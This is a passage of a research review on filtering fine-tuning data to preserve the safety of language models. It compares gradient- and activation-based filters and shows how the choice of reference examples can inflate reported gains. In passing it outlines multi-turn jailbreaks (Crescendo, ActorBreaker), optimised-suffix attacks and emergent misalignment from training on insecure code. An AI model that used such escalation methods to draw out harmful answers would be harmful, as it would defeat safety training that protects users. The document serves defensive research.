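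The attacks came from Crescendo, an automated method that starts with innocent questions and escalates. It drew harmful answers in 149 of 200 attempts. When GradSafe scored each user message separately, its AUC for distinguishing these 149 from 2,000 real conversations was 0.502. The other 51 attempts crashed, leaving only the original harmful request as a plain prompt. Including them raised the AUC to 0.586.

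These two figures are enough to work out the AUC for the plain requests alone, because the AUC for a mixed group of attacks is the average over the attacks in it:

(200 × 0.5856 − 149 × 0.5018) / 51 ≈ 0.83

With the same references, the detector was fairly good at recognising plain requests but no better than chance on the disguised ones. Sheta and colleagues attribute the failure to the attack's structure, because its user messages resemble harmless ones and the detector is never given the model's replies.

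Even so, a plain request that the model would refuse gives a data filter a much stronger signal about refusal than a jailbreak prompt does. If a jailbreak works, the model already complies, so the complying answer is unsurprising and its gradient is small. Jailbreak references might help find data that makes a model easier to trick, but none of these studies tried them in a data filter.

There is some evidence that ordinary references help against disguised attacks. Reddy and colleagues filtered fine-tuning data using single requests with unsafe answers as references. They tested the fine-tuned models with ActorBreaker, which starts with innocent questions about people and objects related to a harmful topic, then leads the model towards that topic over several turns. HarmBench's classifier judged the responses. Compared with removing the same amount of data at random, the filter lowered the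 attack success rate on four models by 2.7 to 6.0 points, with each reduction about two standard errors.

### References from a misaligned model

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. Reddy and colleagues asked whether gradients connect the insecure code to the harmful behaviour that follows.

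They used two models that had already become misaligned in this way, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They asked each model questions unrelated to code, and Claude 5 Opus picked out the clearly misaligned answers as the reference set. They then ranked 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by each example's average gradient similarity to all the references, with no safe references to subtract.

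AUC here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. The table also gives results for the same two models before the insecure-code training.

| Reading model | References from the same model family | References from the other family |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, misaligned | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, misaligned | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral, before | 0.431 | 0.502 |
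| Qwen, before | 0.552 | 0.535 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the filter tends to rank examples in the wrong order. At 0.247, the secure example gets the higher score in about three of every four pairs. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.753, better than Qwen achieved with its own answers. But a developer would know to reverse it only if they already knew which code was insecure.

The table gives the approximate share of each group that a filter would remove at these values if the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width and the filter removed the highest-scoring fifth of all the code.

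| AUC | Insecure code removed | Secure code removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.865 | 37% | 3% |
| 0.552 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.431 | 17% | 23% |
| 0.247 | 8% | 32% |

A developer who screens data before fine-tuning has only the original model, so the bottom half of the AUC table matters most in practice. The best AUC there is 0.552, and Mistral scores 0.431 with its own family's answers as references, which means it ranks the code slightly the wrong way round. With 6,000 examples in each group, the sampling of code gives an AUC a standard error of only about 0.005, so it doesn't explain the 0.431. A new set of references might give a different figure.

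Reddy and colleagues conclude that the gradient connection appears only after a model becomes misaligned. The evidence is strong for Mistral but weaker for Qwen. They also tested smaller Qwen coding models without the insecure-code training. The AUC was 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.549 at 3 billion, 0.573 at 7 billion and 0.590 at 14 billion. The last figure is almost as high as the 0.604 of the misaligned 32-billion-parameter model.

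The high figures for the misaligned models might also be partly due to familiar text. These models had already trained on the insecure code and had written the reference answers themselves, so they would assign both fairly high probability, which might make the gradients of the code and the answers more similar. Insecure code that the models had not trained on would make a better test.

### Author or reader?

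The reading model mattered more than the author of the references in this experiment. With Mistral's answers as references, the AUC was 0.865 when the misaligned Mistral read them and 0.247 when the misaligned Qwen did. With Qwen's answers, it was 0.832 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen. So Qwen's answers were good references, but they worked less well when Qwen read them. Changing the author changed the AUC by only 0.033 with Mistral as the reader, but by 0.357 with Qwen as the reader. The experiment used only two models and one set of answers from each, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

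Filters for ordinary data also depend on which model reads it. Li and colleagues reran the two-sided gradient method of He and colleagues on Alpaca, with the same reference examples for every model. They ranked the data separately with each model's gradients, then trained that model on its top 1,000 items. They measured attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Model | Random items | Gradient method | LARF |
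|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.0% | 49.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.5% | 11.0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.5% | 44.5% | 44.5% |

On Llama 3.1, the gradient method picked items that did less damage than random ones. Alpaca does contain items that damage this model, since LARF found some using the same references. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they reran the gradient method on Llama 3.1, where its top items gave 28.5% and random ones gave 26.25%. The problem probably lies in Llama 3.1's gradients, although the closely related Llama 3 did not have it.

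LARF did well on both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but it flagged different data with each. With the same references and the same chosen layer, its top 1,000 Alpaca items included 356 more point-by-point answers when it used Llama 3.1 than when it used Llama 3, so at least 356 items must differ between the two lists.

GradSafe's performance also depends on which model reads the examples. When Sheta and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GradSafe's scores barely separated attacks from harmless conversations. Scoring each user message separately worked best with Llama, while scoring the whole history at once worked better with Qwen.

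### Data flagged by one model harms others

Items that one model flags can make a different model less safe. He et al. used Llama-2-7B-Chat to select 100 Alpaca items, then fine-tuned three other models on them. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, judged by GPT-3.5 and averaged over five runs.

| Fine-tuned model | Random items | Representation features | Gradient features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (the reader) | 13.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
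| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The flagged items did more damage than random ones on every model, but the less a model resembled the reader, the smaller the margin. For gradient features, it fell from 53.5 points on the reader to 33.0, 17.4 and 14.6 on the other models. Gemma was trained with a lower learning rate, which may explain part of its drop.

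A flagged set can also do more damage to another model than to the model used to select it. Dolly items selected using the 7B model's representation features gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 31.8% on that model and 63.1% on the 13B model. Random Dolly items also did more damage to the 13B model, but the gap between selected and random items still grew from about 24 points to 43.

Reddy and colleagues show that a filter that reads data with one model can work for others. Their filter used only Qwen 3 0.6B to read the data, and the larger models then trained on what remained of Tulu 3 after filtering. The table gives the success rate of attacks with optimised suffixes, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

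| Fine-tuned model | Random removal | Gradient filter | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 52.0% | 37.0% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.0% | 30.3% | 24% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.0% | 41.3% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 7.0% | 28% |

The filter helped most on a model from the reader's own family, but it helped Llama 3.1 8B almost as much, even though that model is more than ten times the reader's size. Nobody repeated the filtering with a Llama or Olmo model as the reader, so it is unknown how much protection those models lost by relying on Qwen's gradients.

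### Why does one signal transfer and the other not?

Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and general bad behaviour is indirect, so it depends more on the particular model and its state. The signal behind their data filter is more general, which would explain why it carries over from a small, ordinary model to several others.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Models that had not trained on insecure code separated the two kinds of code poorly, while an ordinary Qwen model was good enough for the data filter. But the explanation was built to account for these results, so they can't count as a test of it. Other results fit less well. Mistral recognised insecure code almost as well with Qwen's answers as with its own, even though the link is just as indirect for Mistral. The general signal also depends partly on the model, since the data He and colleagues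 selected lost much of its effect on less similar models.

The experiments also measure different kinds of transfer. In the insecure-code experiment, one model reads references that another model wrote, while in the data-filter experiments, one model flags the data and another trains on it. Flagged data could transfer even between models whose gradients have little in common if it had some simple property that harms both. The list format is an obvious candidate, since rewriting random Alpaca answers as lists was enough to make them damaging.

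The insecure-code experiment removes most such shortcuts because the two groups of code look very similar on the surface. Tulu 3 leaves them in place, so a filter can do well there by telling apart broad kinds of data, such as direct questions and worked mathematics, without having to distinguish nearly identical examples. This could explain much of the difference even if the directness of the link doesn't matter.

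The rewritten Alpaca answers would make a good test, since He and colleagues already have the same 100 answers in their original form and as lists. Models from several families could score both versions against the same harmful references. If Reddy and colleagues' explanation is right, models without special training should usually rank the list version higher, whatever their family.

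## Should the reference set be fixed or chosen for each task?

Most of the filters described so far compare every dataset with the same reference examples. In *Two to Tango*, Chen and colleagues argue that one fixed set misses some of the damage, because different fine-tuning tasks threaten different parts of a model's safety. Their method, DualSelect, chooses safe references to suit the training data and updates them as the model changes.

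### Does the training data determine what breaks?

The best independent evidence for this premise is an experiment on harmless answers that would be bad advice in another setting. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built three training sets of 1,000 examples. One covers choosing farm animals by sex, one covers keeping and sharing research data, and one describes dangerous acts factually, such as animals jumping off cliffs. They fine-tuned four models on each set, then asked the models about gender equality among people, the privacy of users' data and physical safety. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers, and the table gives the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were misaligned.

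| Test questions | Before fine-tuning | After animal-breeding data | After research data | After dangerous-acts data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Privacy | 2.2% | 7.6% | 28.2% | 7.3% |
| Physical safety | 20.9% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 27.2% |

Each training set did most of its damage in the matching area, and scores on broad alignment tests barely changed. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the training data did not reliably reduce the privacy damage, but adding good answers from the affected area did.

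The pattern is probably weaker in ordinary data, because Bakman and colleagues wrote the training and test questions to resemble each other. They also measured bad advice, not lost refusals, so even a well-chosen reference set of refusals might miss this kind of damage. But *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), like *Two to Tango*, found that side effects depend on the data. Fine-tuning on a coding dataset increased stereotype bias, and fine-tuning on medical questions lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

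### How DualSelect picks its references

DualSelect draws its safe references from a large pool of prompts and safe answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Training goes as follows.

1. Warm up. The model trains briefly on the task data with no selection, and the average gradient over this period becomes the task direction, t.

2. Score the pool. A reference with gradient r scores

   loss − w cos(r, t)

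   where w is a fixed weight. High scores go to safe answers that the model is already unlikely to give and that training on the task would make less likely still.

3. Pick the references. The top 10% of the pool becomes the reference set, and their average gradient becomes the reference direction.

4. Filter the task data. In each batch, DualSelect ranks the training examples by their loss minus a multiple of their cosine similarity to the reference direction. It keeps the lowest-ranked ones until they hold 90% of the answer tokens and drops the rest.

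5. Correct the update. The model trains on the kept examples, but DualSelect adds the reference gradient, multiplied by 0.2, to the task gradient.

6. Refresh. After each pass through the data (an epoch), the average gradient of the kept examples replaces the old task direction, and DualSelect scores the pool again with the current model.

A fixed set could miss a task's conflict with one of its references. Suppose that one safe reference is a refusal of a fraud request, with gradient (1, 0), and another is a refusal of a self-harm request, with gradient (0, 1). Both have a loss of 1, and w is 1. For a task with direction (−0.8, 0.6), the fraud reference scores 1.8 and the self-harm one 0.4. For a task with direction (0.6, −0.8), the scores swap, so DualSelect would use a different reference for each task. A fixed set containing both would have the average gradient (0.5, 0.5), whose cosine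 similarity to either task direction is only −0.14, even though each task conflicts strongly with one of the references.

### Do the chosen references differ between tasks?

Chen and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and REDORCA, the mixture of ordinary instructions and red-teaming data that Shen and colleagues used to test SEAL. They picked the highest-scoring references for each batch of training data, then compared the sets from different batches. The overlap, which is the number of references in both sets divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.19, compared with 0.010 for random sets.

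An overlap of 0.19 means that two batches share about 32% of their references, so the choice is far from random. Some of the difference between batches may have nothing to do with the task, because the gradient of a single batch is noisy. The loss part of the score is the same for every batch, which makes the sets more alike. To separate the task's effect from noise, one could check whether two maths batches share more references than a maths batch and a coding batch do.

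The sets in this test were probably also smaller than in the main experiments. Two random sets that each hold 10% of the pool would overlap by about 0.05, and a figure of 0.010 implies that each set held about 2%.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the training prompts into reasoning, coding, writing, question answering and maths, and labelled the references by kind of harm. The mix of harms in the chosen references varied between the five groups. This fits the premise that different tasks call for different references, though all five groups come from one dataset.

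Finally, they tested whether the chosen references keep the model closer to its original behaviour. They trained for 50 steps with each kind of reference, then measured the KL divergence between the original and trained models' word probabilities on 1,024 safety prompts not used for selection or training. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they drift apart. Compared with training on the task alone, task-chosen references reduced the median divergence by 0.046 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and fixed references reduced it by 0.025. These are absolute reductions, so they don't show what share of the drift each set prevented. A model's probabilities can also drift without the model becoming less safe.

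### The same training data with different references

The most useful evidence comes from a comparison, again on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and REDORCA, in which Chen and colleagues used the same training examples, those DualSelect had kept, and changed only the references.

The safety score in the table is a win rate, not the share of responses that are safe. GPT-5.3 Chat compares two responses to the same prompt, one from the model under test and one from a model with ordinary fine-tuning, and picks the safer one. A tie counts as half a win. The score averages the win rates on two sets of prompts, so 50 means no safer than ordinary fine-tuning. Full DualSelect scored 87.98. Its ASR, according to an automated judge, was 15.8%, against 52.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

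| References | Chosen | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Once | 80.83 |
| Random | Every epoch | 81.71 |
| Highest loss | Once | 82.94 |
| High loss, gradients agree with the task | Every epoch | 83.86 |
| High loss, gradients oppose the task | Once | 84.48 |
| High loss, gradients oppose the task (DualSelect) | Every epoch | 87.98 |

Usefulness scores ranged only from 64.05 to 64.92. Random references kept about four-fifths of DualSelect's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the benefit here doesn't depend on which references the method uses in training. Freezing the examples gives the random references a slight advantage, because DualSelect had selected those examples with its own references.

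The best fixed set, which scored 84.48, still depends on the task, because Chen and colleagues chose the references that conflicted most with this task's gradients during warm-up. It scored 3.50 points below DualSelect, and that gap measures the benefit of updating the choice as the model changes. Using the task to choose the fixed set added 1.54 points over using the highest-loss references. References that oppose the task also beat references that agree with it by 4.12 points when both sets were refreshed, so the conflict term seems to matter.

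Updating the references once per epoch was enough. A version that updated them more often scored 87.92 and took 1.82 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.34 times for the standard version. More frequent updates should have helped if each batch needed its own references, so much of the variation between batches in the overlap test may be unimportant.

Differences between training runs probably don't explain the gaps. Each figure is an average of three runs, and in the main experiments the safety scores for this model had standard deviations of about 0.2 points or less. A bigger worry is that Chen and colleagues tuned the strength of the correction for DualSelect and then used the same value for all the other reference sets. DualSelect itself did 2.35 points worse at half that strength, so the fixed sets might have done better with a strength tuned for them.

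### A filter and a correction at once

The controlled comparison freezes the set of training examples the model sees, so the references can act only through the correction added to each update. The table therefore shows that the choice of references matters for the correction, but it provides no direct evidence about a filter.

Other ablations come closer to isolating the effect of reference choice. With the correction switched off, DualSelect only filters the data, using references chosen for the task, and it scored 82.36. Removing the same share of data at random scored 56.59, and LARF, Li and colleagues' filter with fixed references, scored 67.29. Task-chosen references could account for some of the 15-point lead over LARF, but DualSelect also uses gradients instead of activations and rescores the data throughout training. No ablation tests the same filter with a fixed reference set.

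The references help DualSelect filter. When Chen and colleagues removed the similarity term, which favours examples that agree with the references, the score fell from 87.98 to 83.68. But this doesn't show that a fixed set of references would have filtered worse.

REDORCA is also easier to filter than ordinary data, because about a fifth of the mixture is red-teaming data. Chen and colleagues ran the full method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it scored 81.85 on the same model, but they compared references only on REDORCA.

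Any filter based on gradient conflict also has limits. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compared harmless training examples by how strongly their gradients conflict with safety. Training on low-conflict examples did less damage, but it still disrupted refusals substantially. This may be why DualSelect needs the correction as well as its filter. With the correction, the task update opposed the reference direction in about 28% of steps, compared with about 41% without it. *NeuronGuard* (2026), a separate training defence, also reports such conflicts in a large share of steps.

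### How much of the pool to use

DualSelect worked best with 10% of the pool as references. It did worse with the full pool. It also did worse with smaller shares, which Chen and colleagues attribute to missing some of the conflicts.

Adding examples to a fixed set mainly makes the average less noisy, but when references are chosen for each task, adding more also changes what the average represents. The highest-scoring references are the ones that the task endangers most, so each further reference is less relevant than the last. At 100%, every task uses the whole pool, and the reference direction is the pool's average. The cancellation in the fraud and self-harm example then becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues prove that weighting references by score is at least as good as equal weighting on their own scoring objective, but they note that this doesn't guarantee a safer model.

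A method can only choose references that are in its pool. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that performance can depend on the pool's coverage and suggest adding to the pool through retrieval or curation. They tested DualSelect only with the HH-RLHF pool, and no other group appears to have published a rerun.

### Choosing by similarity

A simpler way to suit the references to a task is to pick ones that resemble its data. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SPARD* with a defence that trains on safe examples alongside the task. When the loss on a safe example rises above a limit, the method takes an extra step to lower it. The safe examples amount to 3% of the fine-tuning data.

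They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems plus harmful examples amounting to a tenth of the maths data. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over four sources of harmful examples, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. In the middle column, the safe examples are simply part of the training data.

| Safe examples | Mixed into the data | With the extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar to the data | 82.11% | 58.82% |
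| Random | 73.59% | 15.85% |
| Most similar to the data | 74.62% | 16.51% |
| Similar and varied | 74.90% | 9.45% |

Choosing reference examples by similarity alone did no better than choosing them at random, perhaps because most of the pool was similar to the data. In one of the four settings, 69% of the pool had a similarity score above 0.9. Combining similarity with variety did help.

SPARD's selection rule multiplies the relevance of the chosen examples by a determinant that shrinks as they become more similar. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². At the default setting, each example's relevance is raised to the eighth power. Two examples that each have relevance 0.95, with similarity 0.9, then score 0.95¹⁶ × 0.19 = 0.08. Two that each have relevance 0.9, with similarity 0.5, score 0.9¹⁶ × 0.75 = 0.14, so the second pair ranks higher even though its examples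 are less relevant. DualSelect has no such term, so its top references could all concern similar harms.

SPARD measures each safe example's similarity to its closest match anywhere in the fine-tuning data, which include harmful requests. The closest match to a refusal is more likely to be one of those requests than a maths problem. The experiment therefore probably shows the benefit of matching references to the attack, which a developer with harmless data can't do.

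### Evidence that a fixed choice can work

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, use fixed references to score harmless data. They fine-tune a model on 3,000 unsafe answers and take the change in its parameters as a danger direction. They get a safety direction by training the model to prefer safe answers. A training example scores high if its update points towards danger and away from safety.

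To test the ranking, they fine-tuned three models on five groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest, and measured attack success rate (ASR) with Llama Guard 3 as judge. They did this for Dolly and Alpaca, using unsafe answers from either Aegis or BeaverTails, two public safety datasets. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and source of unsafe answers, ASR fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest. One fixed pair of directions could therefore rank both datasets, although both are general instruction collections, so the tasks are not very different.

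The source of the unsafe answers still mattered. In five of six cases, the gap between the riskiest and safest groups was wider with BeaverTails than with Aegis. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alpaca, the gap in ASR was 65 points with BeaverTails and 41 with Aegis.

The state of the model used to score the data also mattered, which fits with DualSelect's gain from refreshing. Wang and colleagues compute scores partly at a checkpoint from a trial fine-tuning run, where safety is especially sensitive to the danger direction. When they used less sensitive states on Qwen3-8B with Dolly, the ASR of the riskiest group fell from 71% to 38%. They sometimes passed over the most sensitive checkpoint because its scores didn't rank the data consistently, so the 10 in 12 result is somewhat optimistic. They suggest adapting the directions in future work.

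Developers can also choose references to suit the model rather than the task. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) selects safety examples to add to the training data without using the task data. It compares the model's own answer to each harmful request with a safe answer, and picks the requests where the model's answer falls furthest short of a refusal. Adding 1% of such examples gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average ASR of 13.70% over seven fine-tuning tasks, compared with 59.23% for random safety examples. DataRx removes no training data, so it doesn't test filters, but a developer could try the same selection for a filter's safe references before building a new set for every task.

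## How can the choice of reference examples inflate a reported gain?

A paper on a data filter usually reports a gain over a baseline, such as random removal or an earlier filter. The choice of references can increase that gain without improving the filter. Researchers may rerun the earlier filter with references that suit it badly, or test their own filter on requests that resemble its references. They may also use a test that favors narrow references, or report error bars that omit the uncertainty from the references. Some of these biases appear in published numbers, while others are only possible.

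### Rerunning a rival with new references

Reddy and colleagues made SafeTulu by scoring Tulu 3's 939,343 examples with their gradient filter and removing the highest-scoring 20%. The suffix attack in their tests was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which starts each suffix as 20 exclamation marks and improves it over 500 steps, trying 512 candidates at each step. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, and HarmBench's classifier classified the responses.

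The table shows the mean ASR over three training runs, with the standard error in brackets. The middle column is Reddy and colleagues' rerun of He and colleagues' two-sided gradient method, which also removed a fifth of the data.

| Fine-tuned model | No filtering | Rerun of the two-sided method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.67% (0.67) | 46.33% (2.60) | 37.00% (1.53) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.00% (1.53) | 35.33% (2.03) | 30.33% (0.33) |
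| Olmo 2 1B | 48.33% (0.33) | 49.00% (1.15) | 41.33% (2.40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% (0.3) | 9.3% (0.7) | 7.0% (0.6) |

SafeTulu beat the rerun on every model by 2.3 to 9.3 points, or 2.4 to 3.1 standard errors. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative drop on Qwen compared with no filtering, which is 10.7 points in absolute terms.

In their published method, He and colleagues averaged 10 harmful answers about illegal activities, but the rerun averaged the unsafe answers to every SafeRLHF request that also has a safe answer. He and colleagues speculated that references from a single category give a less noisy average than a diverse set. If they were right, the rerun put their method at a disadvantage.

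The safe references changed too. He et al. used refusals and explanations of why nobody should answer the request. In SafeRLHF, an answer labeled safe may instead offer harmless help. If many of the paired safe answers do this, the safe and unsafe groups both contain compliance, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of the signal the method needs.

The new references could also have helped. In the simple model of reference-set size, covering many kinds of harm worked better than covering one, and tens of thousands of answers should give a steadier average than ten. Without a run that uses the original references on Tulu 3, it is unclear whether the new ones helped or hurt.

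The gap cannot be attributed to the reference data because there are other differences, such as SafeTulu's clusters and its lack of safe references. Reddy and colleagues do not say whether the rerun kept the ten-token cut. The rerun also used the ranking to remove about 188,000 items, while He and colleagues designed it to find 100 potent ones.

None of this affects SafeTulu's gain over random removal, because random removal doesn't use references. That gain ranged from 2.7 points on Llama 3.1 8B to 15.0 on Qwen, and it is the better evidence that the filter works. But Reddy and colleagues tried only SafeRLHF as a reference set, so they can't say how much of the gain would remain with a different one.

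### Lending the rival your own references

When Li and colleagues compared LARF with the method of He and colleagues, they instead gave both methods the same 100 pairs of harmful answers and refusals, which they describe as a matter of fairness. Different references therefore can't explain the gap between the two methods in their tables, though this particular set may suit one scoring rule better than the other.

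The choice of references could plausibly affect the two methods differently here. LARF uses one activation from the end of each answer, while the gradient method uses only the first ten tokens. If the harmful references tend to open with similar phrases, the gradient method gets 100 nearly identical signals, but LARF can still use what comes later.

A third option is to run each method with the references its own authors chose. Chen and colleagues say that the rival filters in their comparison follow their original protocols, including how any reference models are built. This compares the filters as a developer would find them, but a gain could come from a better scoring rule or from better references. Running a rival filter with your own references isolates the scoring rule, but the rival may do worse than it would have with references its authors chose. A paper that uses only one of these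 designs can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of the references.

### Two reruns of the same methods

Zhang and colleagues also reran LARF and the gradient method when they tested their own filter, DataShield. They used the same three models, two datasets, three sets of harmful requests and judge (Llama Guard 3) as Li and colleagues. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning on the 1,000 items that each method ranked highest, averaged over all 18 combinations.

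| Items used for fine-tuning | In Li and colleagues' tests | In Zhang and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.3% | 17.1% |
| Gradient method | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| LARF | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| DataShield | not tested | 61.5% |

LARF's lead over the gradient method is 15.2 points in the paper that introduced LARF, but 4.9 points in the paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced DataShield. Zhang and colleagues had an interest in beating both methods but little interest in which came second, so their comparison is probably more neutral. On Dolly with Llama 3, the two methods performed equally.

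The training differed, so this doesn't prove that authors' own comparisons favor their methods. Zhang and colleagues accumulated gradients over two batches of eight before each update, while Li and colleagues report only a batch size of eight. Random items did far less damage in the later tests, which suggests that the set-ups differed in ways that affect every row. Zhang and colleagues also don't say which references they gave the rival methods. The 18 combinations come from only six fine-tuned models per method, so a few unusual runs could move the averages a lot.

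The two papers do show that a lead of about 10 points over a competing method can depend on who reran that method. DataShield leads LARF by 7.9 points.

Zhang and colleagues probably copied their SEAL results from Li and colleagues. The SEAL figures match to two decimal places in 16 of the 18 combinations, although the figures for random items differ throughout. If so, Zhang and colleagues' table compares DataShield and SEAL under different training conditions, and readers can't tell how SEAL would have done under the conditions used for DataShield.

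### References and test prompts from one source

A filter has an advantage if its references come from the same collection as the test prompts. The references and prompts will probably share topics, phrasing and typical length, so the filter may protect the model best on the requests in the safety test.

The choice of references could inflate DualSelect's reported gain, because its safe references come from the training split of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and one of its two safety tests, HH, uses prompts from the same project. The other test, HEx-PHI, comes from a different group. The table shows win rates against ordinary fine-tuning for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It compares DualSelect with TOSS, which filters individual tokens, and SQSD, the filter of Wang and colleagues.

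| Method | HH, after REDORCA | HEx-PHI, after REDORCA | HH, after GSM8K | HEx-PHI, after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOSS | 78.84 | 85.36 | 73.28 | 83.81 |
| SQSD | 84.12 | 80.24 | 75.69 | 77.64 |
| DualSelect | 91.08 | 84.88 | 79.48 | 84.21 |

After training on REDORCA, DualSelect is 7 points ahead of the next method on HH and half a point behind on HEx-PHI. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on the other two models. DualSelect led on HH by 6.0 points for Gemma-3-1B and 4.7 for Qwen3-4B, and trailed the best rival on HEx-PHI by 0.3 and 0.4 points.

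This matters for the headline result, which averages the two tests. On Llama 3, DualSelect's average is 5.9 points above that of TOSS, and all of that lead comes from HH. Its average is 5.8 points above that of SQSD, with leads of 7.0 points on HH and 4.6 on HEx-PHI.

DualSelect can also benefit more than an ordinary filter when its references and test prompts come from the same source, because it adds the gradient of its references to each training update. The model is in effect learning to give safe answers in the HH-RLHF style, and the HH test then measures how safely it answers prompts of that style.

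In the controlled comparison that changed only the references, task-chosen references beat a fixed random set by 9.6 points on HH and 4.7 on HEx-PHI. Both sets came from HH-RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show how references from another source would perform. The larger gain on HH is consistent with the idea that choosing better references from a pool helps most on that pool's own test.

There are two good reasons not to dismiss the result. Chen and colleagues kept the reference prompts separate from the training, validation and test prompts, so the model never trained on a test prompt. After training on GSM8K, DualSelect also leads on HEx-PHI, which comes from a different source than the reference prompts, so a shared source can't explain that lead. The lead is 8.2 points on Qwen3-4B, 4.4 on Gemma and 0.4 on Llama 3.

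The training data may explain the difference between REDORCA and GSM8K. HH-RLHF references may resemble both the test prompts and the red-teaming items in REDORCA, which also come from Anthropic. GSM8K has no such items. If so, DualSelect does well on REDORCA partly because its references match the training data. A developer with similar data would also benefit, but one with different data might not.

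### Weaker kinds of overlap

Li and colleagues chose references from 20 category labels and note that these "basically cover" the categories in all three of their tests. The labels include malware, illegal substances, fraud and disinformation, which closely match the four subjects of DirectHarm4, one of the tests. One label contains the name of another test, HarmBench.

A developer who cares about those harms would want such coverage, but it means the results provide little evidence about harms outside the reference set. The coverage may also inflate LARF's gain over random selection, though it shouldn't distort the comparison with the gradient method much, because both methods used the same references.

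Zhang and colleagues took their references from Pure-Bad, which comes from the same paper by Qi and colleagues as HEx-PHI, one of their three tests. In the selection tests, DataShield's average lead over LARF was largest on HEx-PHI, at 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 on DirectHarm4 and 6.4 on HarmBench. A shared source would produce this pattern. In the removal tests, however, the lead was largest on HarmBench, at 6.1 points, compared with 4.8 on HEx-PHI and 3.8 on DirectHarm4. The larger lead on HEx-PHI in the selection tests is therefore more likely to be chance, or something particular to those tests, than a general effect of the shared source.

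### A strong selection result and a small benefit

In their introduction, Li and colleagues report that training on 1,000 flagged items raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39%. They then say that removing such items "substantially" reduces the loss of safety on other tasks. A reader could easily mistake the first result for a measure of how much removal helps.

The table compares the two kinds of test for LARF on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with requests from DirectHarm4.

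| Test | Random items | LARF's items | Effect of LARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on 1,000 items from Alpaca | 25.00% | 52.00% | 27.00 points more damage |
| Remove 2,000 items from Magicoder (code) | 28.00% | 22.00% | 6.00 points less damage |
| Remove 2,000 items from PubMedQA (medicine) | 29.25% | 28.75% | 0.50 points less damage |
| Remove 2,000 items from MetaMath (maths) | 18.75% | 18.00% | 0.75 points less damage |

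DirectHarm4 has 400 requests, so a difference of 0.75 points is three requests. Over all nine combinations of model and dataset, LARF lowered the ASR by an average of 2.7 points compared with random removal. On the same three models, fine-tuning on the items LARF flagged in Alpaca raised the ASR by an average of 23.7 points compared with fine-tuning on random items.

The gap between the selection and removal tests doesn't cleanly measure how far selection tests exaggerate, because the tests also used different datasets and judges. In the removal tests, an attack succeeded only if GPT-4o gave the response its worst rating. Li and colleagues also adjusted fewer parameters in those tests, which probably reduced the damage that any data could do.

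The gradient method shows more clearly how poorly a selection result can predict the effect of removal. With Li and colleagues' references, the Alpaca items it flagged brought Llama 3's ASR on DirectHarm4 to 49%, only 3 points below LARF's result. In the removal tests on the same model, the method lowered the ASR by 2.75 points on Magicoder and 0.75 on MetaMath, but raised it by 3.5 on PubMedQA. Over all nine removal tests, it beat random removal by an average of 0.1 points.

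LARF gave similar results on larger models. Li and colleagues used it to filter PubMedQA and fine-tuned three of these models on the remaining data. Compared with random sampling, LARF lowered the ASR from 56.5% to 55.75% on Llama3-70B, from 36.5% to 36% on Qwen2.5-32B, and from 26.25% to 20.25% on Qwen2.5-72B.

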